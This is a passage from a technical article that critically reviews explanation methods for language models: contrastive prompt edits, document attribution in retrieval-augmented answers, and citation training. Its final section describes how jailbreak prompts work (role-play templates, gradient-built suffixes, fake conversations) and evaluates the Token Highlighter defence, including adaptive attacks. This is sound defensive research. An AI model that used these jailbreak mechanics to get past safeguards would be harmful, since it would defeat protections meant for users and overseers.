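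This contrast reveals very little about why the model answered "Airline". The edited prompt asks a different question, to which a price is a sensible reply, so any competent respondent would have changed their answer, whatever their reason for the first one. The example shows only that the word "price" affected the response. To learn why the model chose flying over the train, a user would need an edit that still asks for a means of transport. For instance, if "best way for someone afraid of flying" still produced "Airline", that would suggest the traveller's needs had little effect on the answer.

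IBM also inaccurately says that the new response would contradict the original one. The example uses the "nli" score, which doesn't compare the two responses. According to IBM's API reference, it measures how the original *prompt* relates to each response. The NLI model classed "Airline" as neutral towards the question and "$1,099" as contradicting it. It is hard to see how a price can contradict a question, which doesn't assert anything. ICX360 has a separate "contradiction" score for comparing the responses.

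The preference score has a related problem. It rates both responses as replies to the original prompt, so the easiest way to lower it is to change the subject. In IBM's *CELL for Natural Language Generation*, the prompt asks for the most popular activities for children of elementary school age, and Flan-T5-Large answers "play dough". CELL changes "popular activities" to "important foods" and gets "a balanced diet", which is a poor answer to a question about activities, so the edit passes. CELL also drops the word "What", apparently for no reason. The simpler search changes "for children" to "online" and gets "wikihow". Both edits meet the threshold, so the explanation a user gets depends on which search they run.

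The result also depends on the scoring model. When IBM repeated the test with Granite-3.3-8B, the original answer was "Playing, reading, drawing, sports, and educational games." CELL changed "activities" to "books" in the prompt, and the model listed children's books such as *Harry Potter*. The preference model rated this list as a *better* reply to the question about activities. CELL reported the edit as a contrast because it accepts score changes in either direction. Most people would probably say the preference model was wrong.

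Some contrasts are more informative. In one of Luss and colleagues' examples, Llama-3.1-8B responded to a question about right-wing conservatism that political trends are complex. When CELL removed "right-wing", the model gave the opposite answer. A user might not have expected this from two such similar questions, so the edit helps show that the word affects the response.

CELL can split a prompt into segments and edit only those the user selects. With the museum article from earlier, a user could let CELL change the article but not the question about when the museum was founded. If changing "2003" to "2005" in the article changed the answer to 2005, the user would know the model got the year from the article.

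Luss and colleagues also apply CELL to conversations, editing only the assistant's earlier turns. Another language model, Mixtral-8x7B, rates the assistant's next reply on qualities such as helpfulness, and CELL looks for an edit that changes the rating. In one example, making an earlier turn less serious led the assistant to give inadequate directions. In another, the assistant's reply became less urgent when CELL removed an earlier statement that the user's roommate was harming themself. Because the user's messages stayed the same, these edits show what the assistant's earlier turns contributed. Luss and colleagues present these examples as illustrations and don't report how often the method works on conversations.

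### How often CELL finds a contrast

Luss and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, using 500 prompts from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a set of questions that raise moral issues. The table shows the flip rate, the percentage of prompts for which the search found an edit that passed the threshold. The standard errors are one or two percentage points.

| Score | Words per piece | m-CELL, 8B | CELL, 8B | m-CELL, 70B | CELL, 70B |
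| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference | 1 | 85 | 89 | 88 | 88 |
| Preference | 2 | 90 | 95 | 89 | 95 |
| Preference | 3 | 88 | 95 | 86 | 93 |
| Contradiction | 1 | 56 | 58 | 62 | 66 |
| Contradiction | 2 | 59 | 71 | 66 | 79 |
| Contradiction | 3 | 54 | 68 | 63 | 78 |

Both searches found preference contrasts more often than contradictions. This may be because changing the subject is enough to make a response less preferable, while a contradiction has to stay on the subject and disagree. CELL did about as well as m-CELL with single words and better with longer pieces.

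The edits changed between 12% and 34% of the prompt's words on average. For a question as long as the one about Los Angeles, that is about two to four words. CELL's edits were larger than m-CELL's in 11 of the 12 comparisons, as expected, since CELL always replaces at least two pieces.

Luss and colleagues also compared CELL with a baseline that prompts Llama-3.1-8B to write the edit with as few changes as possible. They then ran the edited prompt through the model being explained. (Seeing its earlier answer may bias a model, so *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) also recommends testing such edits in a fresh context.) In tests on the 8B model at seven temperatures, which control how random its responses are, CELL's edits produced a contradiction 75% to 85% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% for the baseline. A judge model, Prometheus 2, also rated CELL's edited prompt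 closer in meaning to the original in 51% to 61% of cases, compared with 36% to 48% for the baseline.

The gap in contradictions is large, but the comparison is uneven. CELL can try dozens of edits and check each one with an NLI model, the same kind of model Luss and colleagues used to judge the results, while the baseline gets one attempt and no feedback. A fairer test would let the baseline write as many edits as CELL tries and keep the highest-scoring one.

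The researchers didn't ask people whether the responses contradicted each other. In related work on text classification, *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models and 90 people whether edited texts now belonged in a different category. Even the best model judges' flip rates differed from the human ones by about 23 percentage points on average. Models that were better at classifying texts were not more reliable judges of edited ones. These edits were meant to change a text's correct category rather than a model's behaviour, but the finding is a reason to treat CELL's flip rates with caution.

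Luss and colleagues used a further 500 news articles from XSum to measure how much computation the methods need. With the BLEU score, the number of calls CELL made levelled off as the articles got longer, partly because its budget is fixed. They had to stop m-CELL after two minutes per explanation, and it was much less competitive on long articles. They report no flip rates or edit distances for these summaries, so the experiment shows that CELL is practical to run on long texts but not that its explanations are good.

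### Edits that should not have mattered

CELL runs the model once on each edited prompt, so if the model's responses vary from run to run, a new response may differ from the original by chance rather than because of the edit. Goethals and colleagues deal with this by running every prompt many times. They pass the responses to a classifier that detects some characteristic, such as toxicity, and look for words whose removal brings the characteristic's frequency or average score below a threshold. To remove a word, they replace it with an underscore. Unlike CELL, they also require that no smaller part of the edit would be enough.

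In one experiment, models wrote news stories from headlines, and a classifier judged whether each story leaned left, right or neither way. For "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", eight out of ten stories by OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, leaned right. Masking "Trump" reduced the number to zero, which is plausible, but masking "to" reduced it to one. Unlike the change from "way" to "price", this edit shouldn't affect the response, so the result reveals something about the model that a user wouldn't have guessed.

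The difference is too large to be a coincidence. If masking "to" had no effect and the true rate were still 80%, the chance of getting only one story in ten would be 1 in 240,000. But the cause may be the underscore rather than the missing word. A visible gap makes the text look less like a headline, so the model may write something less like a news story. Replacing "to" with other words that fit the sentence would help show which explanation is right.

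Goethals and colleagues' test with synonyms avoids this problem. They collected the 20 words that appeared most disproportionately in their explanations, then chose 100 new headlines containing many of them. OLMo's stories for these headlines leaned right 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. When the researchers replaced the 20 words with synonyms, such as "legal case" for "lawsuit" and "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", the figure fell to 31.4%. The headlines kept much the same meaning, so this is good evidence that OLMo's output depended on wording that should have made little difference.

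It is less clear whether the explanations found the right words, because the researchers didn't try replacing 20 other words for comparison. They did run such a control in an experiment on story prompts, where the average negative sentiment score was 0.39. Paraphrasing the sentences that the explanations identified lowered the score to 0.28, but paraphrasing random sentences lowered it to 0.31, so most of the improvement didn't depend on which sentences were paraphrased. The political classifier may also have introduced errors. A story about "Netanyahu" may repeat the name, and the classifier may associate the name itself with right-leaning news.

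An explanation is also less useful when many others work equally well. The search stopped at five explanations per prompt, and for OLMo's political stories it found 4.77 on average, most of them single words. If masking any one of five words in a ten-word headline changes the result, it makes little sense to call one of them the reason.

Rare behaviour is harder to explain because chance has a larger effect on the results. In the toxicity experiment, the threshold was five toxic responses in 100, and one of OLMo's prompts initially produced six. If the true rate was 6%, a mask with no effect would produce fewer than five in about 28% of tests. The researchers also picked prompts with unusually high counts, which would tend to fall on a second run even without a mask.

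Running each prompt repeatedly takes a lot of compute. With ten responses per prompt, testing each word of a ten-word headline takes 110 responses, compared with ten for CELL's explanation of the Los Angeles answer. With 100 responses per prompt, as in the toxicity experiment, the same test would take 1,100.

Sometimes there is no edit to find. If a model's stories lean right whatever the headline, masking words won't change that. Goethals and colleagues suggest that an empty result can therefore point to the model, rather than the prompt, as the source of the behaviour. However, their search stops after 60 seconds, so an empty result may only mean that it ran out of time.

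## Explaining a retrieval-augmented answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents related to a question and places them in the prompt for the model to answer from. A company might use RAG to answer questions from its own manuals or files. Attribution scores can help a user see which documents influenced the answer. The scores are harder to interpret when the model could also have answered from its parametric memory (what it knows from training), as in the pandas example.

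### Scoring documents and sentences

The HotpotQA question about King Crimson, which the model had to answer from several short articles, is a small example of this task.

The user first chooses which parts of the prompt to score. The question and any formatting instructions should stay in every perturbation. Deleting the question would make almost any answer unlikely, so the question would get a huge score that is no help in judging the documents.

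Titles are less straightforward because they can contain evidence. In their HotpotQA experiments, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept an article's title in the prompt as long as at least one of its sentences remained. The title therefore gets no score of its own, and the scores of the article's sentences include its influence.

The next choice is whether to score documents or sentences. Document scores help the user choose which source to open, and sentence scores help them find where to look in it. IBM's *MExGen for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, an example notebook for ICX360, uses both. It scores whole documents, then a mix of documents and sentences, and finally tests how faithful both explanations are to the model.

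Starting with documents also saves computation. Suppose a search returns ten documents of four sentences each. MExGen removes at most two units at once by default, so there are 56 versions of the prompt to test. If it then splits the top two documents into sentences, the prompt has 16 units and at most 137 versions, for a total of at most 193 runs. Scoring all 40 sentences from the start would take 400 runs with the default settings.

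With so few units, a user can compute exact Shapley values, since five documents have only 32 subsets and ten have 1,024. Exact values are useful because search results often repeat one another, and MExGen's limit on removals can give a fact a score of zero if three documents state it. *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) examines how closely approximations that need less computation match exact document scores, including when documents repeat or complement each other.

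The final step is to read the scores beside the text. ContextCite's four highest-scoring sentences for the King Crimson answer come from two articles:

| Article | Sentence | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Album | Release date | 7.96 |
| Artist | List of collaborators, including King Crimson | 5.17 |
| Album | Description as the second solo album | 4.88 |
| Album | Grammy nomination | 2.93 |

ContextCite's model is linear, so a document's total is the sum of its sentence scores. The three album sentences add up to 15.77, about three times the score of the sentence about collaborators. Someone checking the answer needs both articles, one for the date and the other for the link to King Crimson, so the album article isn't three times as useful to them. The Grammy nomination is irrelevant to the question, and some of its score may belong to the article's title, which stays in the prompt whenever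 that sentence does.

### Linking words to documents with MIRAGE

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIRAGE, a method that traces the answer back to the documents. MIRAGE adapts PECoRe, the procedure behind Inseq's `attribute-context` command, to produce ordinary citations.

Like PECoRe, MIRAGE first compares the model's predictions for each answer token with and without the documents. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

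$$m_i = \sum_{v} P^{\text{ctx}}_i(v)\,\log\frac{P^{\text{ctx}}_i(v)}{P^{\text{no ctx}}_i(v)}$$

Here $v$ runs over every token the model could write at position $i$. The result is zero if the documents make no difference to the predictions. MIRAGE selects tokens whose value is at least one standard deviation above the average for the answer. Users can instead set the threshold with human-labelled examples.

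For each selected token $y_i$, MIRAGE then finds the token $y_i^{\setminus c}$ that the model would have written without the documents. It uses a gradient to measure how much each document token affects the choice between the two:

$$a_{ij} = \big\lVert \nabla_{x_j}\big(p(y_i) - p(y_i^{\setminus c})\big)\big\rVert_2$$

where $x_j$ is the embedding of document token $j$. MIRAGE keeps the three highest-scoring document tokens, or the top 5%, and cites the documents that contain them. A sentence's citations are all the documents linked to any of its selected tokens.

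In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, a user asks how a small paper bar code in a library book sets off the alarm when nobody has checked the book out. According to one of the five documents the search returns, each book contains a security strip that staff "desensitize" when they lend the book and "sensitize" when it comes back. Zephyr, an open model with seven billion parameters, gives this explanation but omits the citations its prompt asked for. MIRAGE links words such as "desensitized" to the right document and cites it for both sentences of the answer.

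In response to the same question, Zephyr also wrote that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms. One document mentions entering a code, but as a way to stop the siren after it has gone off. Zephyr and an NLI model called TRUE both cited that document, while MIRAGE cited nothing.

Qi and colleagues count this as a success for MIRAGE because the document doesn't support the statement. However, MIRAGE is supposed to find what the model used. If Zephyr misread the document, a contributive method should still cite it, as in the museum example. Zephyr probably did draw on the document, because in a second run it correctly stated that a password at the keypad can cancel the alarm, and MIRAGE traced that statement to the same document.

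The selection rule may explain the missing citation. Because the threshold depends on the rest of the answer, a sentence can go uncited just because other sentences depend on the documents more. MIRAGE can also add an unwarranted citation. Once it has selected an answer token, it always cites something, because some document tokens are always in the top 5%.

#### How MIRAGE performed

Qi and colleagues first compared MIRAGE with human judgments on short answers in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. MIRAGE needs the internals of the model that wrote the answer, so they tested it only on the 1,144 of 4,720 examples where they could reproduce the answer. Using the top 5% of document tokens, MIRAGE agreed with the annotators 83.4% of the time, or 86.7% with a threshold set on 142 labelled examples. TRUE, which has 11 billion parameters, reached 84.2% when the researchers translated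 everything into English, but only 68.0% on the original text.

They then tested longer answers on ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The models answered from five documents and cited them, but Zephyr left 54.5% of its sentences without a citation and Llama 2 left 62.4%. The researchers removed the citations and used MIRAGE to add new ones. They used TRUE to measure precision, which falls when citations are irrelevant, and recall, which falls when statements lack support from the documents they cite. The F1 score combines the two.

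| Model | Citations from | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr | The model | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr | MIRAGE | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| Llama 2 | The model | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 2 | MIRAGE | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

MIRAGE clearly improved Zephyr's citations. For Llama 2, it found more of the supporting documents but also cited more irrelevant ones. Both models are old and small, and neither was specifically trained to cite sources, so the gap may be narrower for current models.

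The annotators and TRUE checked only whether a document *supports* a statement, so Qi and colleagues describe their measurements as evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

MIRAGE needs little compute for short answers. It needs two forward runs of the model and one gradient calculation for each selected token, while ContextCite needs at least 32 runs. But MIRAGE can't explain a model that is available only through an API.

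### Checking and improving an answer

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested whether attribution scores can help a model judge its own answers. They reasoned that a statement is more likely to be wrong if the sentences that led to it don't support it. They used Llama-3-8B and 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions.

For each question, the model wrote a short answer, and ContextCite scored the context with 256 ablations. The model then merged the question and answer into a single statement, such as "The capital of France is Paris". The researchers gave it only the highest-scoring sentences, or for HotpotQA the whole article around each of them, and asked whether it could conclude that the statement was correct. They used the probability of "yes" as a confidence score.

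They used the AUC to measure how well this score separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. On both datasets, the AUC was substantially higher when the model saw only the top sentences than when it saw the whole context.

In the other experiment, the model answered from the full context, ContextCite picked the sentences that most influenced that answer, and the model answered again from those sentences alone. The second answers had a higher average F1 score, which here measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. The improvement held with the top 2 to 16 sentences on HotpotQA and the top 8 to 128 on Natural Questions.

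Keeping only the sentences behind a model's wrong answer can lead it to the right one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that a model can fail in two ways. It may rely on the wrong sentences, in which case keeping only those sentences doesn't help. It may also find the right sentences but misinterpret them because irrelevant text distracts it, and removing that text can then fix the answer.

Both experiments compared the selected sentences only with the full context, so they don't show whether ContextCite chooses better sentences than a simple similarity search, which would take far less computation than 256 runs of the model. When a long context is full of irrelevant text, almost any sensible selection might improve the answer.

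### Training a model to cite with SelfCite

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use ablations to train a model to cite better, so that it doesn't need them each time it answers. The model writes a statement $r$ and cites a set of sentences $E$ from the context $C$. Their reward for the citation has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)}_{\text{probability drop}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)}_{\text{probability hold}}$$

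The probability drop is large if the statement becomes unlikely without the cited sentences, which suggests that they are necessary. The probability hold is high if the statement stays likely when the model sees only those sentences, which suggests that they are sufficient. The terms with the full context cancel, so the reward is $\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a statement has a log probability of −4 with the full context, −10 without the cited sentences and −5 with only those sentences. Removing the cited sentences gives a drop of 6 and keeping only them gives a hold of −1, so the reward is their sum, 5. If another sentence repeats the same fact, citing only one copy gives a drop of 0 and a reward of −1, while citing both brings the reward back to about 5. The reward is therefore higher for citing every copy, even though a reader needs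 only one.

Chuang and colleagues started from LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained on 45,000 examples to produce citations. For each statement, they sampled ten possible citations and chose the one with the highest reward. On average, the ten samples included fewer than five different citations. They then used 2,000 questions to train the model to prefer the chosen citations to its original ones.

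The chosen citations tended to be longer, so the model could have learned just to cite more. To prevent this, the researchers added random nearby sentences to original citations that were too short. With this padding, the trained model's citations had an F1 score of 71.5 on HotpotQA. Without it, the score was 60.5, which is lower than before training.

They tested the model on LongBench-Cite, which covers five datasets of questions and summaries. GPT-4o judged whether the citations supported the statements.

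| Citation method | Average F1 |
| --- | --- |
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 |
| Best of ten citations | 77.5 |
| Training | 77.9 |
| Training, then best of ten | 79.1 |

Training alone therefore gave slightly better results than sampling ten citations for every statement. It hardly changed the answers' correctness score, which rose from 69.6 to 69.8.

Chuang and colleagues also report an F1 score of 68.9 for ContextCite with 256 ablations and conclude that SelfCite is significantly better. But ContextCite was explaining a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and GPT-4o judged whether the cited text supported the answer rather than whether it influenced the model to produce it.

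For the same reason, SelfCite's gains show that its citations are more useful for checking an answer, but they don't show that the citations are more faithful. The trained model generates its citations as text. They may reflect what it learned about its own use of context, but a user would need to run a new ablation to confirm that for a particular answer.

The reward also depends on the model needing the context. If the model can produce a fact without the context, the statement stays likely with or without the cited sentences, so good and bad citations both get rewards close to zero. Trinh and colleagues criticise SelfCite for this reason.

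### When the model already knows the answer

To study this problem, Trinh and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B and two Qwen3 models new knowledge by fine-tuning them on cybersecurity documents, then checked how the attribution scores changed. Without any context, Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the subject rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and the smaller Qwen model's rose from 53.8% to 96.8%.

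For each of 1,987 questions, the researchers built a context from six relevant passages, three from documents they had used for fine-tuning and three from documents they had held back. They then ran ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley on each model before and after fine-tuning.

The methods ranked the passages quite differently for the two versions. Agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most. Two random rankings of six passages would average a little over 0.3, so for some methods the agreement was barely better than chance.

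Trinh and colleagues consider this a failure, because a passage that supports the answer does so whether or not the model has seen it before. But contributive attribution measures a passage's effect on a particular model, so the passage's score *should* fall if fine-tuning means the model no longer needs it. The result is better evidence that contributive scores measure support poorly than that the methods miscalculate them. Fine-tuning may also change rankings for other reasons, which a comparison with models fine-tuned on unrelated text could have revealed.

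The researchers also tested whether the scores could reveal which passages the model had learned. They used only questions that a model answered correctly without context after fine-tuning but not before. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, they labelled a passage as new if it received more than an equal share of the total score, and as already known otherwise. For ContextCite and TracLLM, they used a similar rule that also took into account how well the model could answer without context.

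The best result was 52% correct, when guessing would give 50%. Changing the threshold didn't help. This is a more serious problem for users, who can't take a low score as a sign that the model already knew what was in the passage, because the passage may be irrelevant instead.

#### Looking inside the model

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, look in a model's internal states for evidence of memory. They argue that the output alone can't show whether the model read a fact in a document or remembered it, because it can write exactly the same sentence in both cases.

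Their method runs the model with and without a passage and records its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. For each chosen layer $\ell$, it measures how far the state moves in a particular direction:

$$\text{shift}_\ell = \langle h^{c}_\ell - h^{0}_\ell,\; v_\ell\rangle$$

Here $h^{c}_\ell$ and $h^{0}_\ell$ are the states with and without the passage, and $v_\ell$ is the direction in which their difference varies most across a set of sample passages. A simple classifier then uses the shifts to predict whether the passage was in the model's training data.

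Yu and colleagues tested nine Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, each on 250 short Wikipedia passages. The "seen" passages dated from before March 2017 and the "unseen" ones from after February 2018. Their classifier separated the two with an AUC between 0.71 and 0.95, depending on the model. The best of three standard methods, which use only the probability of the passage's text, reached 0.55 to 0.60. Most of the information came from the hidden states, since leaving out measurements of the output changed the average AUC by less than 0.01.

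The labels behind these impressive figures are doubtful. The models came out years after 2018, so their training data could easily have included the "unseen" passages. The classifier may partly be detecting differences between older and newer articles. Its accuracy changed little when the passages compared were on similar topics, which suggests that it isn't simply detecting a difference in subject matter, but other effects of age remain possible.

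Results on other datasets are also hard to reconcile. The AUC was 0.84 to 0.97 on a set of books but only 0.48 to 0.55, no better than guessing, on another set of Wikipedia passages. Yu and colleagues suggest that the method failed there because the seen and unseen passages came from different sources. But the method worked well on the books, which they describe as divided by source too.

The researchers say their method can't certify whether a particular answer came from the context or from memory. It detects only an average difference between passages that were probably in the training data and passages that probably weren't. A model can still answer from a familiar document, and it can answer from memory when an unfamiliar document resembles something it learned. Finding no difference doesn't show that a model relies on its context either, because the method may fail to detect its use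 of memory. To go further, Yu and colleagues propose experiments that force a model to use one source or the other, so that the correct label for each answer is known.

### What a low score means

A low leave-one-out score for a document shows only that the model would have been about as likely to give the same answer without it. The document may be irrelevant, another document may contain the same fact, or the model may have learned the fact in training. If the score is estimated from a sample of ablations, it may also be wrong.

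One extra run without any documents helps narrow this down. The table uses invented log probabilities to show how to read the result for a document A that supports the answer.

| All documents | Without A | No documents | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | −6.0 | −7.0 | The answer depends on A |
| −0.5 | −0.6 | −7.0 | The other documents are enough |
| −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.8 | The model can answer from memory |

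The last row shows that the model *could* have answered from memory, not that it did. It may have copied the answer from A and would have used its memory only if A had been missing. Editing the document, as with the date in the museum article, can show whether A overrides what the model remembers. If it does, the answer changes to match the edit. But this test shows how the model handles a conflict between the document and its memory, and it may behave differently when they agree.

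None of these tests shows whether the answer is correct, so a user still needs to check that the cited text supports it. An NLI model can do some of this checking, but someone should read the passage when the claim is important, because TRUE's mistake about the keypad shows that such a model can classify similar wording as support.

Whether the model relied on the document matters even when the answer is correct. In the pandas example, the model's answer matched the documentation about a command that works in version 1 of the library but was removed in version 2. If a company updates its documentation, a model that was answering from memory may keep recommending the old command, even with the new page in its prompt.

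## Finding the words that matter in a jailbreak prompt with Token Highlighter

Token Highlighter, the third method in ICX360, looks for the words in a jailbreak prompt that most affect whether a model agrees to help. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024) presented it mainly as a defence that scores tokens to find the influential ones, then weakens them before the model answers. ICX360 includes only the scoring step and offers the scores as an explanation.

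A jailbreak prompt typically surrounds a harmful request with other text, such as a role for the model to play, or adds a string of seemingly meaningless tokens. Someone investigating the prompt wants to know which added text got the model to comply. Earlier researchers noticed that successful jailbreaks often make the model open its response with agreement, such as "Sure, here's". Hu and colleagues therefore measure how much each token affects the probability of an agreeable opening, instead of trying to explain the whole harmful response.

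### Scoring the tokens

One fixed sentence stands for agreement: "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." The method computes how likely the model is to begin its response with that sentence. Hu and colleagues call the negative log probability the affirmation loss:

$$L(x) = -\log P(y \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n)$$

Here $y$ is the fixed sentence and $x_i$ is the embedding of the prompt's $i$-th token. A lower loss means the model is more likely to agree. As with Captum's target texts, the model doesn't have to write the sentence itself.

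A token's score is the length of the gradient with respect to its embedding:

$$\text{Influence}(x_i) = \big\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n)\big\rVert_2$$

The gradient contains one slope for each number in the embedding. The method finds the gradient's length by squaring the slopes, adding the squares and taking the square root of the sum. Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, but a made-up example with two is enough to show the calculation. If the slopes were 0.3 and −0.4, the score would be 0.5.

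Token Highlighter scores every token with one forward pass and one backward pass through the model, which takes much less computation than ContextCite's 32 runs.

The attack that adds a meaningless suffix uses a similar calculation to choose the suffix's tokens. It follows the gradient of the probability that the model begins its reply agreeably. Token Highlighter therefore measures the sensitivity of almost the same quantity that this attack tries to increase. Other attacks don't use gradients, so they are a harder test of the method.

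### Soft removal

To turn the scores into a defence, Hu and colleagues select the highest-scoring share $\alpha$ of the prompt's tokens, which they call the critical set $\mathcal{Q}$. They then shrink those tokens' embeddings:

$$x'_i = \begin{cases}\beta\, x_i & \text{if token } i \text{ is in } \mathcal{Q}\\ x_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The model answers from the altered embeddings. Hu and colleagues call this soft removal, because a value of $\beta$ between 0 and 1 weakens a token without erasing it. Earlier studies found that deleting tokens stopped many jailbreaks but made the model much worse at answering ordinary questions.

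In the main experiments, $\alpha$ is 0.25, so a 40-token prompt has ten tokens in the critical set. With $\beta$ at 0.3, the embedding of each of these ten tokens shrinks to 30% of its original length.

Token Highlighter weakens a quarter of the tokens in every prompt, including harmless questions, because it has no score threshold for deciding whether a prompt is a jailbreak. The defence works only if this damages jailbreaks much more than it damages ordinary questions.

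### Results on Llama 2 and Vicuna

Hu and colleagues tested the defence on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, a version of Llama 2 further trained on 70,000 shared conversations. Both models date from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The team applied six types of attack to each of 100 harmful requests. A separate safety model, Llama Guard 2, classified the responses as safe or unsafe.

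The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on Vicuna. In the middle column, the researchers shrank randomly chosen tokens as a control.

| Type of attack | No defence | Random tokens | Token Highlighter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meaningless suffix | 87 | 49 | 14 |
| Rewriting guided by the target model's probabilities | 89 | 72 | 1 |
| Rewriting by another model | 48 | 50 | 27 |
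| Rewriting by another model, with several versions per round | 63 | 55 | 38 |
| Many fake conversations before the request | 66 | 29 | 0 |
| Fixed role-play template | 85 | 75 | 5 |
| **Average** | **73.0** | **55.0** | **14.2** |

The control is the best evidence that the scores identify important tokens. Shrinking random tokens lowered the average attack success rate by 18 percentage points, while shrinking the highest-scoring ones lowered it by about 59. The method was least effective against the two types of attack in which another model had rewritten the prompt. More than half of those that worked on the undefended model still worked.

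Llama Guard 2 labels a response only as safe or unsafe, so a muddled answer with no harmful content would count as a success for the defence, just as a refusal would. A lower attack success rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model recognised the request and refused it.

On Llama 2, Token Highlighter lowered the average attack success rate from 11.5% to 1.8%, while shrinking random tokens lowered it to 3.0%. Out of 600 attacks, that is 11 successes versus 18, a difference that could be due to chance. Almost all of the benefit on this model may therefore come from disturbing the prompt, no matter which tokens are shrunk.

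#### Comparison with other defences

The paper gives two different figures for the best comparable defence on Vicuna, Gradient Cuff, a detector by the same researchers. The text reports that Gradient Cuff lowered the average attack success rate to 24.3%, but the rates for each type of attack in the full results average 40.8%. If the full results are correct, the text understates Token Highlighter's advantage.

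"Comparable" here means that the defence leaves the model about as useful as before. Hu and colleagues measured usefulness by having GPT-4 compare the model's answers to 805 ordinary questions with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the tested model's answer.

| Defence on Vicuna | Attack success (%) | Win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
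| None | 73.0 | 77.2 |
| Random tokens shrunk | 55.0 | 74.3 |
| Token Highlighter | 14.2 | 69.8 |
| Gradient Cuff | 40.8 | 73.8 |
| Semantic Smoothing | 13.2 | 30.1 |
| Perplexity filter | 58.5 | 70.5 |

Semantic Smoothing stopped slightly more attacks than Token Highlighter, but it made Vicuna far less useful because it has the model answer many summarised versions of a prompt and then combines the results. The perplexity filter, which rejects prompts that look unlike natural text, blocked every attack that used a meaningless suffix but had no effect on the other five types.

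Token Highlighter lowered Vicuna's win rate by 7.4 points, whereas shrinking random tokens lowered it by only 2.9. So the high-scoring tokens also seem to matter more than average in harmless questions. Llama 2's win rate fell less, from 76.3% to 74.7%.

The results depend heavily on how far the embeddings shrink. With $\beta$ at 0.4 instead of 0.3, 46.3% of attacks on Vicuna succeeded, more than three times as many. With $\beta$ at 0.5, Vicuna was as useful as without a defence, but 59.7% of attacks succeeded. Weakening half of the tokens with $\beta$ at 0.3 reduced the success rate to 8.0%, but the win rate dropped to 58.8%. Hu and colleagues chose a different $\beta$ for each model to balance safety and usefulness. They report these trade-offs on the same prompts as the main results, so the defence might work less well on new ones.

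The paper also combines Token Highlighter with a system prompt that reminds the model to answer responsibly. On Vicuna, 42.7% of attacks succeeded with the reminder alone and 2.3% with both. The combination reduced the win rate from 68.4% to 53.6%.

#### Attackers who know about the defence

Hu and colleagues adapted two attacks to Token Highlighter, because a defence can look strong only because the test attacks weren't designed to get past it. The first attack optimised a suffix against the model with soft removal already in place, which raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points on Vicuna and 2 on Llama 2. The second used another model to rewrite the request based on feedback from the protected model, which raised the success rate by 4 points on Vicuna and 1 on Llama 2.

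These modest increases suggest that knowing about the defence isn't enough to defeat it easily. But the researchers designed both attacks themselves, and an outside team with more time might have found a better one.

### A later test on newer models

A year later, in *Attention Slipping*, the same researchers tested the method on four newer models (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025). They used jailbreak prompts that had already succeeded, so the success rate without a defence was 100%.

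| Model | Attack success with Token Highlighter (%) | Win rate without defence (%) | Win rate with Token Highlighter (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 76 | 79.5 | 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64 | 79.1 | 80.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28 | 86.8 | 84.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25 | 87.1 | 87.4 |
| **Average** | **48** | **83.2** | **82.9** |

The defence hardly affected usefulness, but about half of the attacks still worked. This is partly because $\beta$ was 0.5 for every model, a mild setting that had also left most attacks working on Vicuna. The researchers chose it to match the success rate of their own new defence, so the table doesn't show the best that Token Highlighter could do.

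Some of the improvement may also be due to chance, since a prompt that worked once could fail the second time even without a defence. The researchers don't report rerunning the prompts without the defence, and this test has no control with random tokens.

The 2025 paper also proposes that jailbreaks work by drawing the model's attention away from the harmful request. For each prompt, the researchers compared the model's attention to the request with and without the added text. A ratio of 1 would mean that the added text made no difference. On Gemma-2-9B, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 at the start of the suffix attack to 0.3 at the end, as the attack improved the suffix.

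Token Highlighter partly reversed this. The more it shrank the embeddings, the higher the ratio rose and the fewer attacks succeeded. The added text may therefore work partly by drawing the model's attention away from the request, rather than by giving it a reason to agree. But the fact that the two changes occurred together doesn't prove that the shift in attention caused the drop in successful attacks.

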